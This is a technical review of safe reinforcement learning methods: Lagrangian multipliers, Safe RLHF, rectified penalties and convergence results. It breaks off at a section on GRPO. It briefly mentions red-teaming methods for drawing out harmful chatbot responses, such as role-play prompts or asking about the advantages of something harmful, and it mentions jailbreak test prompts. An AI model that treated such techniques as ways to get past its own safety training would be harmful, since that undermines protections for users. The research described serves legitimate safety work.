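| CarButton | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.7 (34.8) | 0.1 (24.2) |

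CSPO stayed within budget on all nine tasks, EPO on eight and PPO-Lagrangian on five. C-TRPO did so on all five velocity tasks but only one navigation task. On the four tasks shown here, CSPO had the highest return of any method within budget. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, however, FOCOPS, PID and C-TRPO were also within budget and had returns at least 35% higher than CSPO's.

Some of CSPO's lead may come from tuning. Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's α to 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for velocity tasks, but used the same multiplier settings for PPO-Lagrangian on every task. They also tested a rule that sets α automatically from the size of the violation. It controlled cost about as well as a well-chosen fixed α, but did not consistently achieve higher reward.

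Settings had a large effect on the older methods too. PPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal was 21.8 here and 13.0 in OmniSafe's own benchmark, although both used the OmniSafe library, the same budget and 10 million steps. The PID method's return was 6.4 here, but Spoor and colleagues, who used much smaller controller gains and longer training, got a return of 24.7 with a cost of 30.8. One paper's ranking can therefore depend as much on the paper's settings as on the algorithms.

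### Violations during training

A policy that ends within budget may have spent much of its training over it. Belouadah and colleagues counted the rounds in which the average cost was over budget, leaving out the first 30% of training, so the maximum is 350. They also measured how many rounds each method took to get back within budget:

| Task | Rounds over budget: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | Rounds to recover: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
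|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 66 | 112 | 144 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| CarButton | 116 | 214 | 108 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Ant | 123 | 122 | 135 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Hopper | 13 | 83 | 114 | 2.3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |

On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO both finished with a cost just under 25, but each had been over budget in about 35% of the rounds counted. CSPO's violations were shorter but more frequent. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, though it had more rounds over budget on PointButton. The comparison did not include CPO or the other trust-region methods.

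Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the average cost per step over the whole run (the last column of the Safety Gym table). PPO-Lagrangian's average was about a quarter of PPO's, and CPO's was about two thirds of PPO's. This measure counts every unsafe step but doesn't show swings in cost. A run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 scores the same as one that stays at 25.

Such swings are more typical of PPO-Lagrangian. *Safety-Gymnasium* found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost was more often far above or far below the budget during training, while CPO's stayed closer to it. A PID controller reduced the time spent far above the budget. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian oscillated and often broke its limit, and in *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above its limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026)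 found that both methods generally complied but varied around the limit. These three 2026 papers each propose a rival method, so the researchers had less reason to tune PPO-Lagrangian and CPO carefully.

Newer methods may be making progress on Doggo, the hardest robot. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that its method, CCPO, broke the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of trajectories on Doggo's Goal task, with a return close to that of the best comparison method. On a racing-car task, staying safe reduced CCPO's return.

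No method in this family can avoid all violations during training. Ray and colleagues explain that algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. For physical robots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises separate safeguards, such as a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

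## Did adaptive multipliers beat fixed weights in language-model RLHF?

Two studies from 2023 found that adaptive multipliers beat fixed weights, one with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and the other with GPT-2. Neither reports the most direct control, a run with the weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settled, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from adapting the weight.

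In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot using PPO-Lagrangian with a learned cost. They also changed how people label responses and how the cost model learns from those labels.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, a person comparing two answers to a dangerous question has to decide whether a useful answer is better than a refusal. Dai and colleagues avoided this by asking for two separate rankings. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

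The same group at Peking University had already used this approach to build a public dataset, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). About 70 crowdworkers checked question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They judged each pair as a whole, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counted as safe. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

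The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct answers to 16,851 questions. Workers agreed on 82% of the safety labels but on only 61% of the harmlessness comparisons and 62% of the helpfulness comparisons, so separate rankings still left a lot of disagreement. Agreement on these comparisons was higher in the Safe RLHF project, at 69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness, compared with 62% when workers gave a single overall preference.

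Dai and colleagues also trained a chatbot with ordinary PPO on the single overall preference labels. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The two approaches used different labels and different training methods, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each.

BeaverTails has been used outside constrained training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which presents a later dataset from the same team, reports 439,870 downloads and says Llama 3's developers used BeaverTails to control risks in deployment.

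### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, with the same loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For two responses to the same prompt, where the first is more harmful and C₁ and C₂ are their costs, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma(C_1-C_2)-\log\sigma(s_1C_1)-\log\sigma(s_2C_2)$$

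Here s is +1 for a response that workers labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless.

The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 3 to every cost would leave it unchanged. If a model were trained on comparisons alone, a budget of zero would therefore be arbitrary. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the costs of harmful responses above it and those of harmless responses below it. If a harmful response has a cost of 2 and a harmless one has a cost of −1, the three terms add up to 0.49. If both costs rise by 3, the total rises to 2.18, because the harmless response now has a positive cost.

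A cost is therefore roughly the log-odds that a worker would call the response harmful. At a cost of zero, both labels are equally likely, and at −3 the chance of a harmful label is about 5%. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

### The constrained objective and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a cost of at most zero for every response. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead, although very safe responses can then offset harmful ones:

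$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d$$

(In the paper, d has the opposite sign.) They estimated the average cost J_C with a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, and updated the multiplier with

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C-d)$$

where α is its learning rate. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the speed of adjustment depend on λ itself. Suppose α is 0.01 and the cost is 2 over budget. In one update, λ rises by 0.53 if it starts at 5, by 0.02 if it starts at 1, and by only 0.0002 if it starts at 0.1. A multiplier that has fallen close to zero while the chatbot was safe would therefore react very slowly if the chatbot became harmful again.

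The KL penalty enters in two halves. One half reduces the reward and the other half increases the cost. After the program subtracts λ times the cost and divides by 1 + λ, the total for a response is

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The weight on drift stays at β/2 whatever the value of λ, so a large multiplier can't overwhelm the KL penalty, but this also limits how far it can reduce harmful responses. In the earlier example of a chatbot with two responses, β was 1 and the budget allowed the harmful response 10% of the time. With the split penalty, the chatbot would still pick the harmful response 12% of the time however high λ rose. With β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, the limit makes no practical difference in that example.

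The pretraining term from InstructGPT has a constant weight and is not divided by 1 + λ. Because the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1, changes in λ don't shift the overall balance between reinforcement learning and this term. The researchers had no access to the original pretraining text, so they used Alpaca's supervised fine-tuning examples instead.

The published loss clips the cost term in the same way as the reward term, even though the goal is to lower cost, but the code may not do this. Such clipping would remove the gradient when a harmful token has become more likely, which is when the correction is needed, and would not limit how far the token's probability could fall. Clipping the combined advantage, as in the version of PPO-Lagrangian described earlier, avoids both problems.

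### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Alpaca-7B is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, workers labelled new responses, then the researchers trained new reward and cost models and ran PPO-Lagrangian. They called the resulting chatbots Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

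Workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The set included prompts written for each of the 14 harm categories and a tenth of the prompts used to attack the chatbots, so neither figure measures how often the models respond harmfully in everyday use.

Beaver-v3 also became more helpful. The table shows its gains in Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, with the share of comparisons that each gain implies it would win against Alpaca-7B:

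| Judge | Helpfulness | Implied win rate | Harmlessness | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |
| People | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |

These results measure the whole process, because much more than λ changed between rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from attacks on the chatbot | no | yes | yes |
| Budget for average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
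| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the supervised examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost model: pairs ranked correctly | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model: safety labels predicted correctly | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Red-teaming probably contributed a lot to the fall in harmful responses. Researchers looked for prompts that got harmful responses from the latest chatbot, for example by asking it to play a role or to explain the advantages of something harmful, and added the successful ones to the training prompts. Each round after the first also used the previous round's chatbot as the reference model, so the KL penalty started again from zero and allowed more total drift from Alpaca-7B. Training with a fixed weight over the same three rounds might have produced much of the same fall.

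The cost model's accuracy matters because its scores are used to update λ. A unified cost model, trained on balanced data from all three rounds, ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly and predicted 85.8% of safety labels correctly. It was wrong about roughly one response in seven, too often to reliably measure a harm rate as low as 2.45%, a figure that comes from human labels.

### The comparison with seven fixed weights

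To test the multiplier itself, Dai and colleagues trained chatbots to maximise R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each chatbot's responses with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Fixed weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. The researchers attribute this difference to Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier, λ, which falls once the chatbot meets the safety constraint, so that training focuses on helpfulness instead of making an already safe chatbot safer.

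This is plausible for a short training run, but it can't be the whole explanation if every run trains to completion. Because of the KL penalty, each weight has a single best policy, so a fixed weight equal to the final λ should lead to the same policy as the adaptive run, provided both runs apply the KL penalty the same way.

The best fixed weight may lie between the tested values. In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and an ordinary KL penalty, raising the weight from 0.78 to 1.22 cuts the probability of the harmful response from 90% to 10%. A search that jumps from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2 could easily miss the right value. A real chatbot answers many different prompts, so its average cost should change more gradually, but the gaps between tested weights are still wide.

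The KL penalty may also have hurt the runs with extreme weights. The fixed-weight formula doesn't divide by 1 + ν, so if the runs followed it as written, a weight of 100 made the cost signal a hundred times larger while the KL penalty stayed the same, leaving almost no effective limit on drift. This doesn't explain the result at ν = 1, where the two formulas differ only by a factor of 2 and have the same best policy. That run is therefore the fairest comparison, and it also did worse than Safe RLHF.

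Only GPT-4 evaluated the models trained with fixed weights. Its instructions for scoring harmlessness included the rule that a response which is already safe "has to try to bring more helpful information", so the harmlessness score partly measured helpfulness. GPT-4 and human evaluators broadly agreed about the improvement from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, but that improvement was very large, so their agreement is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can judge the smaller difference between Safe RLHF and a fixed weight of 1 or 2.

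The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

The choice of base model probably favoured adaptive multipliers. Alpaca-7B started with harmful responses to about half of the evaluation prompts and ended with almost none, so the weight needed on the cost model's score changed a great deal during training. The multiplier would need to adjust less for a chatbot that starts close to its cost limit. Alpaca-7B was also already dated, and Dai and colleagues suggested moving to Llama 2.

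The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that Safe RLHF's training procedure worked better on Alpaca-7B than a coarse set of fixed weights, but weak evidence that adaptive multipliers beat well-tuned fixed weights in general. CPO was not a baseline, so the experiment can't show whether a constrained update would have done better than either approach.

### Thresholds for several reward models

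*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used multipliers to prevent over-optimisation rather than to prevent harm. Developers often combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality, and have to choose how to weight them. Each model also stops being a good guide above a different score. Stopping training early doesn't solve this, because one score may already be too high while another can still improve.

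The researchers use the term *proxy point* for the score beyond which further increases reduce quality. They looked for proxy points using GPT-2, which generated the next remark in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording of GPT-2's remark matched that of a human's. The other was 1 if a classifier gave both remarks the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

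They first trained GPT-2 with PPO on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. With each reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The two rewards were correlated, so the best combination was not simply the two separate peaks. The researchers fitted a surface to the data from all the runs and found its highest point at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. They used these two numbers as thresholds in several ways:

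| Method | What training aims for | Role of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | high weighted sum of the rewards | none |
| PPO-SAT | small weighted squared distance from the thresholds | targets |
| All-PPO | high weighted sum of the rewards | upper limits |
| μ-PPO | low KL divergence from the original model | lower limits |
| ξ-PPO | low KL divergence from the original model | exact values |

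μ-PPO and ξ-PPO make staying close to the original model the main objective and treat the rewards as constraints. Each reward has its own multiplier, which rises while the reward is below its threshold and falls while the reward is above it. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can become negative, so that training pushes an excessive reward back down.

To keep the multipliers from growing too large, ξ-PPO passes each one through the tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1. If the results are w₁ for intent and w₂ for METEOR, PPO trains on the combined advantage

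$$A=(2-w_1-w_2)\,A_{\mathrm{KL}}+w_1A_{\text{intent}}+w_2A_{\text{METEOR}}$$

If the intent score is too low and METEOR is too high, the weights might be 1.5 on staying close to the original model, w₁ = 0.8 on raising intent and w₂ = −0.3 on METEOR. Moskovitz and colleagues used little momentum for the multipliers, because more momentum could keep a weight high long after the reward had reached its threshold. They also measured each reward directly instead of using the critic's predictions, which were inaccurate enough early on to move the multipliers the wrong way.

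### Results against fixed-weight PPO

Over five runs per method, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores. μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO, possibly because its intent score kept rising past the threshold. All-PPO did less well, probably because it maximises the same rewards that its constraints limit, which made its multipliers oscillate. Moskovitz and colleagues took some care with the fixed-weight baseline, choosing its weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points.

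ξ-PPO needed accurate thresholds. When the researchers lowered both by 10%, it improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. When they raised both by 10%, training put too little weight on the KL objective and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three runs each. ξ-PPO was more stable on average, since PPO's constant weights don't stop the rewards from passing their proxy points. But one ξ-PPO run became unstable after about twice the usual training time, and its evaluation score dropped.

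The comparison favours ξ-PPO in one respect, because its thresholds contain information about where to stop that came from the evaluation score. The researchers used the same score to choose the fixed weights, but a weight can't specify a stopping point. A fairer baseline might have been fixed-weight PPO stopped when its evaluation score peaked. The PPO baseline was also only partly fixed, because it used an adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.5. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adapting the balance between reward models and holding each one at a threshold, but it doesn't compare adaptation with no adaptation.

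Another weakness is the evaluation score, which averaged three measures of similarity to the human reply and three measures of length and variety. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it because it fell when either reward rose too far, and they state that it was not meant to represent human preferences. In one sample conversation, GPT-2 had to supply a patient's reply to a doctor who had just offered to examine them. After ξ-PPO training, its reply was a question about a fever, as though from the doctor, yet it scored higher than any other method's reply. The results show that multipliers can hold rewards near chosen values and that this improved one automatic score, but not that people would prefer the conversations.

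Finding the thresholds took several training runs, so the researchers also tried searching for them during a single run. They trained GPT-2 to reach one pair of thresholds, checked the evaluation score, and used Nelder-Mead, a standard search method, to choose the next pair. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten ordinary runs, and still gave strong results. However, it needs repeated access to the evaluation score, which would be expensive if the score came from people.

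### Later experiments

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares Safe RLHF with PPO trained on reward alone and with a new method, PbCRL, which learns its constraint from preferences. The win rates are against the supervised fine-tuned model:

| | PPO on reward alone | Safe RLHF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness win rate | 72.5% | 79.4% | 80.7% |
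| Harmlessness win rate | 60.7% | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| Average reward | 2.78 | 4.05 | 4.22 |
| Average cost | −0.57 | −2.97 | −3.03 |

Safe RLHF again improved both qualities. Its higher reward is puzzling, because PPO on reward alone had no cost to trade against. According to the paper, helpful responses also tend to be harmless in this setting. That could explain why the two goals conflict so little, but a constraint can't raise the highest reward achievable under the same KL penalty. The runs probably differed in some other way. For example, if this version of Safe RLHF split the KL penalty as the original did, the penalty would have held back reward less than usual whenever λ was below 1. The table has no fixed-weight method, so it is evidence for including a cost but not for adapting its weight.

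*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Safe RLHF's constrained objective to test whether a new algorithm converges. The test used the language model Pythia-70m, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Alpaca-7B, so the result is a poor guide to large chatbots.

ξ-PPO has also had a later trial. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts it to a single reward model built from a language model. With only one reward model, there are no weights between rewards to balance, so this version leaves out the problem that ξ-PPO was designed to solve.

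Other researchers have changed the constraint or the training method. HC-RLHF, an earlier method from Chittepu and colleagues, requires high confidence that the chatbot is safe. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps Safe RLHF's PPO training but uses a fixed penalty instead of the adaptive multiplier.

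## Can a fixed penalty replace the adaptive multiplier?

In theory, a fixed penalty can replace the adaptive multiplier if it applies only to cost above the budget. Its weight then doesn't need exact tuning, as long as it is large enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from October 2025, trains a chatbot this way and reports much safer responses than Safe RLHF, though its experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from the new penalty. Other researchers keep the multiplier and try to stop it from oscillating.

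### Charging only for the excess

A linear penalty charges for every unit of cost. A *rectified* penalty charges only for cost above the budget:

$$J_R(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The weight κ stays constant. A policy within budget pays nothing, so it gains nothing by lowering its cost further. The table shows the cost of the best policy in the two-response example, where the budget is 0.1, β is 1 and the matching multiplier λ* is 3.20:

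| Weight | Cost with a linear penalty | Cost with a rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.10 |

With a penalty coefficient below 3.20, the linear and rectified penalties have the same effect, because the policy is over budget and both penalties rise by the same amount for each extra unit of cost. Above 3.20, the linear penalty keeps pushing the cost down past the budget, while the rectified penalty stops pushing once the cost reaches it.

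The rectified penalty's advantage over the linear one grows when the KL coefficient β is small. At β = 0.02, only a very narrow range of linear weights keeps the cost near 0.1, but any rectified weight above 1.05 gives exactly 0.1. With no KL penalty, every rectified weight above 1 makes the right mixture of responses the only optimum, and no linear weight does.

When the duality gap is zero, a policy that exceeds the budget by x can get at most λ*x more reward than the best policy within budget. The rectified penalty subtracts κx, so if κ is larger than λ*, any policy that exceeds the budget scores lower than the best policy within it. Optimisation researchers call this an *exact penalty*.

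*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for P3O, which adds a rectified penalty to PPO. The paper states the result for any κ at least as large as the largest multiplier, but κ has to be strictly larger to rule out ties. In the example without a KL penalty, a weight of exactly 1 makes every policy that picks A at least 10% of the time equally good.

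Their proof also assumes that the best policy within budget maximises the Lagrangian, which may be false for a neural network. This assumption fails in the earlier problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.6. The multiplier at the best allowed solution is 0.75, but a rectified penalty with weight 1 still gives sin x = 1, because moving there from the best allowed solution lowers cos x by 0.8 and adds a penalty of only 0.4. The weight has to exceed 2 to enforce the limit. A rectified penalty can therefore solve this problem, which no linear penalty can, but the multiplier is a poor estimate of the weight it needs.

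The penalty needs a sharp corner at the budget. Belouadah and colleagues note that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, usually becomes exact only as its weight goes to infinity. In the two-response example, a squared penalty with a weight of 100 leaves the cost at 0.115, because its slope falls to zero at the budget. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another smooth curve, which keeps some slope below the budget, and acknowledges that this may reduce the best achievable reward.

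### How large should the weight be?

A very large κ satisfies the theorem's condition but makes training worse. P3O estimates the cost of a new policy from the old policy's data, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error in its objective grows in proportion to κ. They suggest either raising κ gradually up to a cap or rescaling the advantages so that one value suits many tasks.

On the four-legged ant's Circle task, with a cost limit of 50, P3O averaged a reward of 254 and a cost of 46 over five runs. CPO averaged a reward of 214 and a cost of 58, and PPO-Lagrangian a reward of 190 and a cost of 28. In the later tests of C-TRPO, however, P3O's cost stayed far below the limit, which shouldn't happen with an exact penalty.

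Noise in the measured cost is a likely reason the penalty weight κ still matters. Suppose the program applies the penalty only when a batch's average cost is over budget. Training then settles roughly where the penalty is active in a fraction λ*/κ of batches, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. With λ* = 3.2 and κ = 20, that is 16% of batches, which puts the true cost about one standard error below the budget. Raising κ lowers this fraction and pushes the true cost further below the budget.

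A policy known to be safe gives an upper limit on λ*. If the policy is ξ below the budget, λ* is at most the gap between its reward and that of the best policy within budget, divided by ξ. (Both rewards include the KL penalty.) In the two-response example, always choosing B is 0.1 below the budget and earns 0.425 less reward than the best policy within budget, so λ* is at most 4.25. Developers don't know the best policy's reward before training, so they would need to estimate it.

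### Certifiable Safe RLHF: a new cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, changes both the cost model and the training objective of Safe RLHF. One of its objections is that learning from comparisons can give a safe response a positive cost, which marks it as harmful, merely because another response is safer. In its example, five responses give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. With the safer response's cost fixed at −0.9, the comparisons push the other safe response's cost up to 0.1.

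The example doesn't match Safe RLHF's published loss, which repeats the safety labels with every comparison. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the second response's cost settles at −0.45, which is still safe. Training could also satisfy the comparison by lowering the first response's cost.

The other objection is that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave a harmful score to an answer that refused to help someone obtain government data and called the method "dangerous and unethical". On 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's own test data, it flagged all 534 harmful ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, far below the 86% that Dai and colleagues reported for their unified cost model. A misplaced cutoff between safe and harmful could explain the difference.

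Pandit and colleagues used a classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe as the cost. They fine-tuned the top six layers of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs. When they trained the classifier on Safe RLHF's data instead, it misjudged 22 of the safe test responses and 8 of the harmful ones. Dai and colleagues had less success with a plain safety classifier, so the quality of the classifier probably matters more than the choice between training on labels and training on comparisons.

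### What does "certifiable" cover?

The new training objective is a rectified penalty with a weight of 20. It rectifies the average, not each response: the program applies the cost gradient at full weight if a batch's average cost is over budget, and not at all otherwise. (An optional step, which picks the best of several finished answers, does rectify each one.)

The certificate is a theorem about the policy that exactly maximises this objective. If κ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, that policy's average cost exceeds the budget by at most ε. This is because a policy more than ε over budget would score below zero, while the best policy within budget scores at least zero. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative; if they can range from −R_max to R_max, the required κ doubles.

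The guarantee is weak at the penalty weight used, κ = 20. The training settings clip scores at 50, so with R_max = 50 the theorem allows the cost to exceed its limit by 2.5, which is more than the cost's whole range. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty and does not account for errors in the cost model or in training, so the guarantee does not cover individual answers or actual harm.

The published settings list budgets of −0.4 and −0.5, but a cost between 0 and 1 can't average less than 0. If the program used these budgets with costs in that range, the penalty was always active and worked as a linear penalty with a weight of 20. The minus signs may be misprints, since the cost term in the printed training loss also has the wrong sign and would reward harm.

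### Did the rectified penalty make the chatbot safer?

People compared responses to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. With ties counted as half a win, they preferred the new chatbot to Safe RLHF's 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. Against SACPO, which trains for one goal and then the other, the figures were 60% and 52%.

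A more informative experiment changed the cost model and the training objective separately. Pandit and colleagues tested the four resulting chatbots on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test set. People judged the responses, as did WildGuard, a separate safety classifier:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
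| Safe RLHF | rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. This is the best direct evidence so far that a fixed weight can do better than an adaptive multiplier in RLHF.

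The result is weaker evidence for rectification, because the experiment did not include a linear penalty with a weight of 20. A heavy weight on cost might have produced the same gain without rectification. The researchers also chose 20 after trying several weights, but kept the rest of the training setup from Safe RLHF, whose multiplier was tuned for a cost model on a different scale.

The test of a larger weight adds to the doubt. At a weight of 30, the cost model scored every response as safe, but many became less helpful. An exact penalty gives the same policy at 20 and 30 if both are above the threshold. Noise or a penalty that was always active could explain some of the difference.

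### The case for keeping multipliers

An adaptive multiplier adjusts during training, so developers choose its learning rate instead of a fixed weight. In the classification task where none of their fixed weights met the 70% target, Ramirez and colleagues reused the same 20 numbers, which span six orders of magnitude, as learning rates for a multiplier. Fifteen of these learning rates met the target. The multiplier reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

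They concede that a finer search might find a working weight. They also exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, so the result doesn't count against rectified penalties. A multiplier has one advantage over both kinds of penalty, because it can adjust when a new reward model or a new mix of prompts changes the weight that the budget requires.

The *augmented Lagrangian* keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty on the excess. The multiplier supplies the steady pressure needed at the budget, so the penalty's weight can stay finite, and the penalty damps the oscillation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that a multiplier update which also reacts to the latest change in the excess has essentially the same effect. The two methods update the model identically when a constraint must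 hold exactly, and they converge to the same solutions when it is an upper limit, such as a safety budget.

That equivalence assumes one ordinary gradient step on the model for each multiplier update. PPO usually takes several steps, and the researchers recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself in that case.

### Predicting the next step

Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods apply only to a mixture of all the policies from training, and the final policy may violate the constraint even when the mixture satisfies it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that using the mixture would require storing every policy and picking one at random. *Last-iterate convergence* means that the final policy itself approaches the best one.

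Li, Ju and Shroff seek this guarantee for RLHF in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (February 2026). In each round, their method takes a trial step to predict the next policy and multiplier. It then returns to the starting point and updates the policy using the predicted multiplier, and the multiplier using the predicted policy's cost. The idea comes from earlier work on CMDPs, including *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023).

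The distance from the best policy and multiplier provably shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The proof requires bounded rewards, at least one policy strictly within budget, and a reference model that gives every allowed response a minimum probability. It also assumes exact updates over all possible policies. For a neural network, the guarantee is only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the best policy, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update.

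Their small example has two responses, a 30% limit on the probability of the riskier one, and β = 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method keeps oscillating, while theirs converges. But near the solution, ordinary simultaneous updates also settle if the multiplier's step size is below β/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24, because the KL penalty damps the oscillation. The prediction step allows the multiplier to use a larger step size.

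Li, Ju and Shroff then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. They deliberately made training unstable by setting the multiplier's learning rate to 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. Their method met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary update ended with worse safety. The same reward and cost models scored the results, so it is unclear whether people would notice a difference. It is also unclear whether the advantage would remain at normal learning rates.

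The program they tested was also simpler than the one in the proof. It used PPO for the policy and changed only the multiplier's update, replacing the current excess g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the excess falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, so the multiplier slows down before it overshoots. This is proportional-integral control with equal gains, applied to the logarithm of λ.

Lu and colleagues later proved last-iterate convergence for a method that has no prediction step. It adds an entropy bonus and continually shrinks the multiplier towards zero. The number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε^3.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. The proof covers small problems and simple log-linear policies, not neural networks.

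### What is left to tune?

| Setting or change | Linear penalty | Rectified penalty | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | must closely match λ* | must exceed λ*, but not by too much | only a starting value |
| Multiplier's learning rate | none | none | needs tuning; a prediction step allows higher rates |
| All rewards double | raise the weight | weight may become too low | adjusts during training |
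| All costs and the budget double | halve the weight | old weight is still high enough | quarter the learning rate to keep the same behaviour |
| Budget | not in the objective | must be set | must be set |

The budget has to suit the scale of the cost. With Safe RLHF's cost model, a cost of −0.5 corresponds to roughly a 38% chance that a worker would call the response harmful, but with a classifier that outputs probabilities, a budget of −0.5 is impossible to meet because probabilities can't be negative. An adaptive multiplier would reveal that mistake by continuing to grow, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating as a warning sign. A rectified penalty would stay on without giving this warning.

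## What changes when the critic is removed, as in GRPO?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic, rescales the rewards for each prompt, which can weaken or cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier.

### How GRPO works

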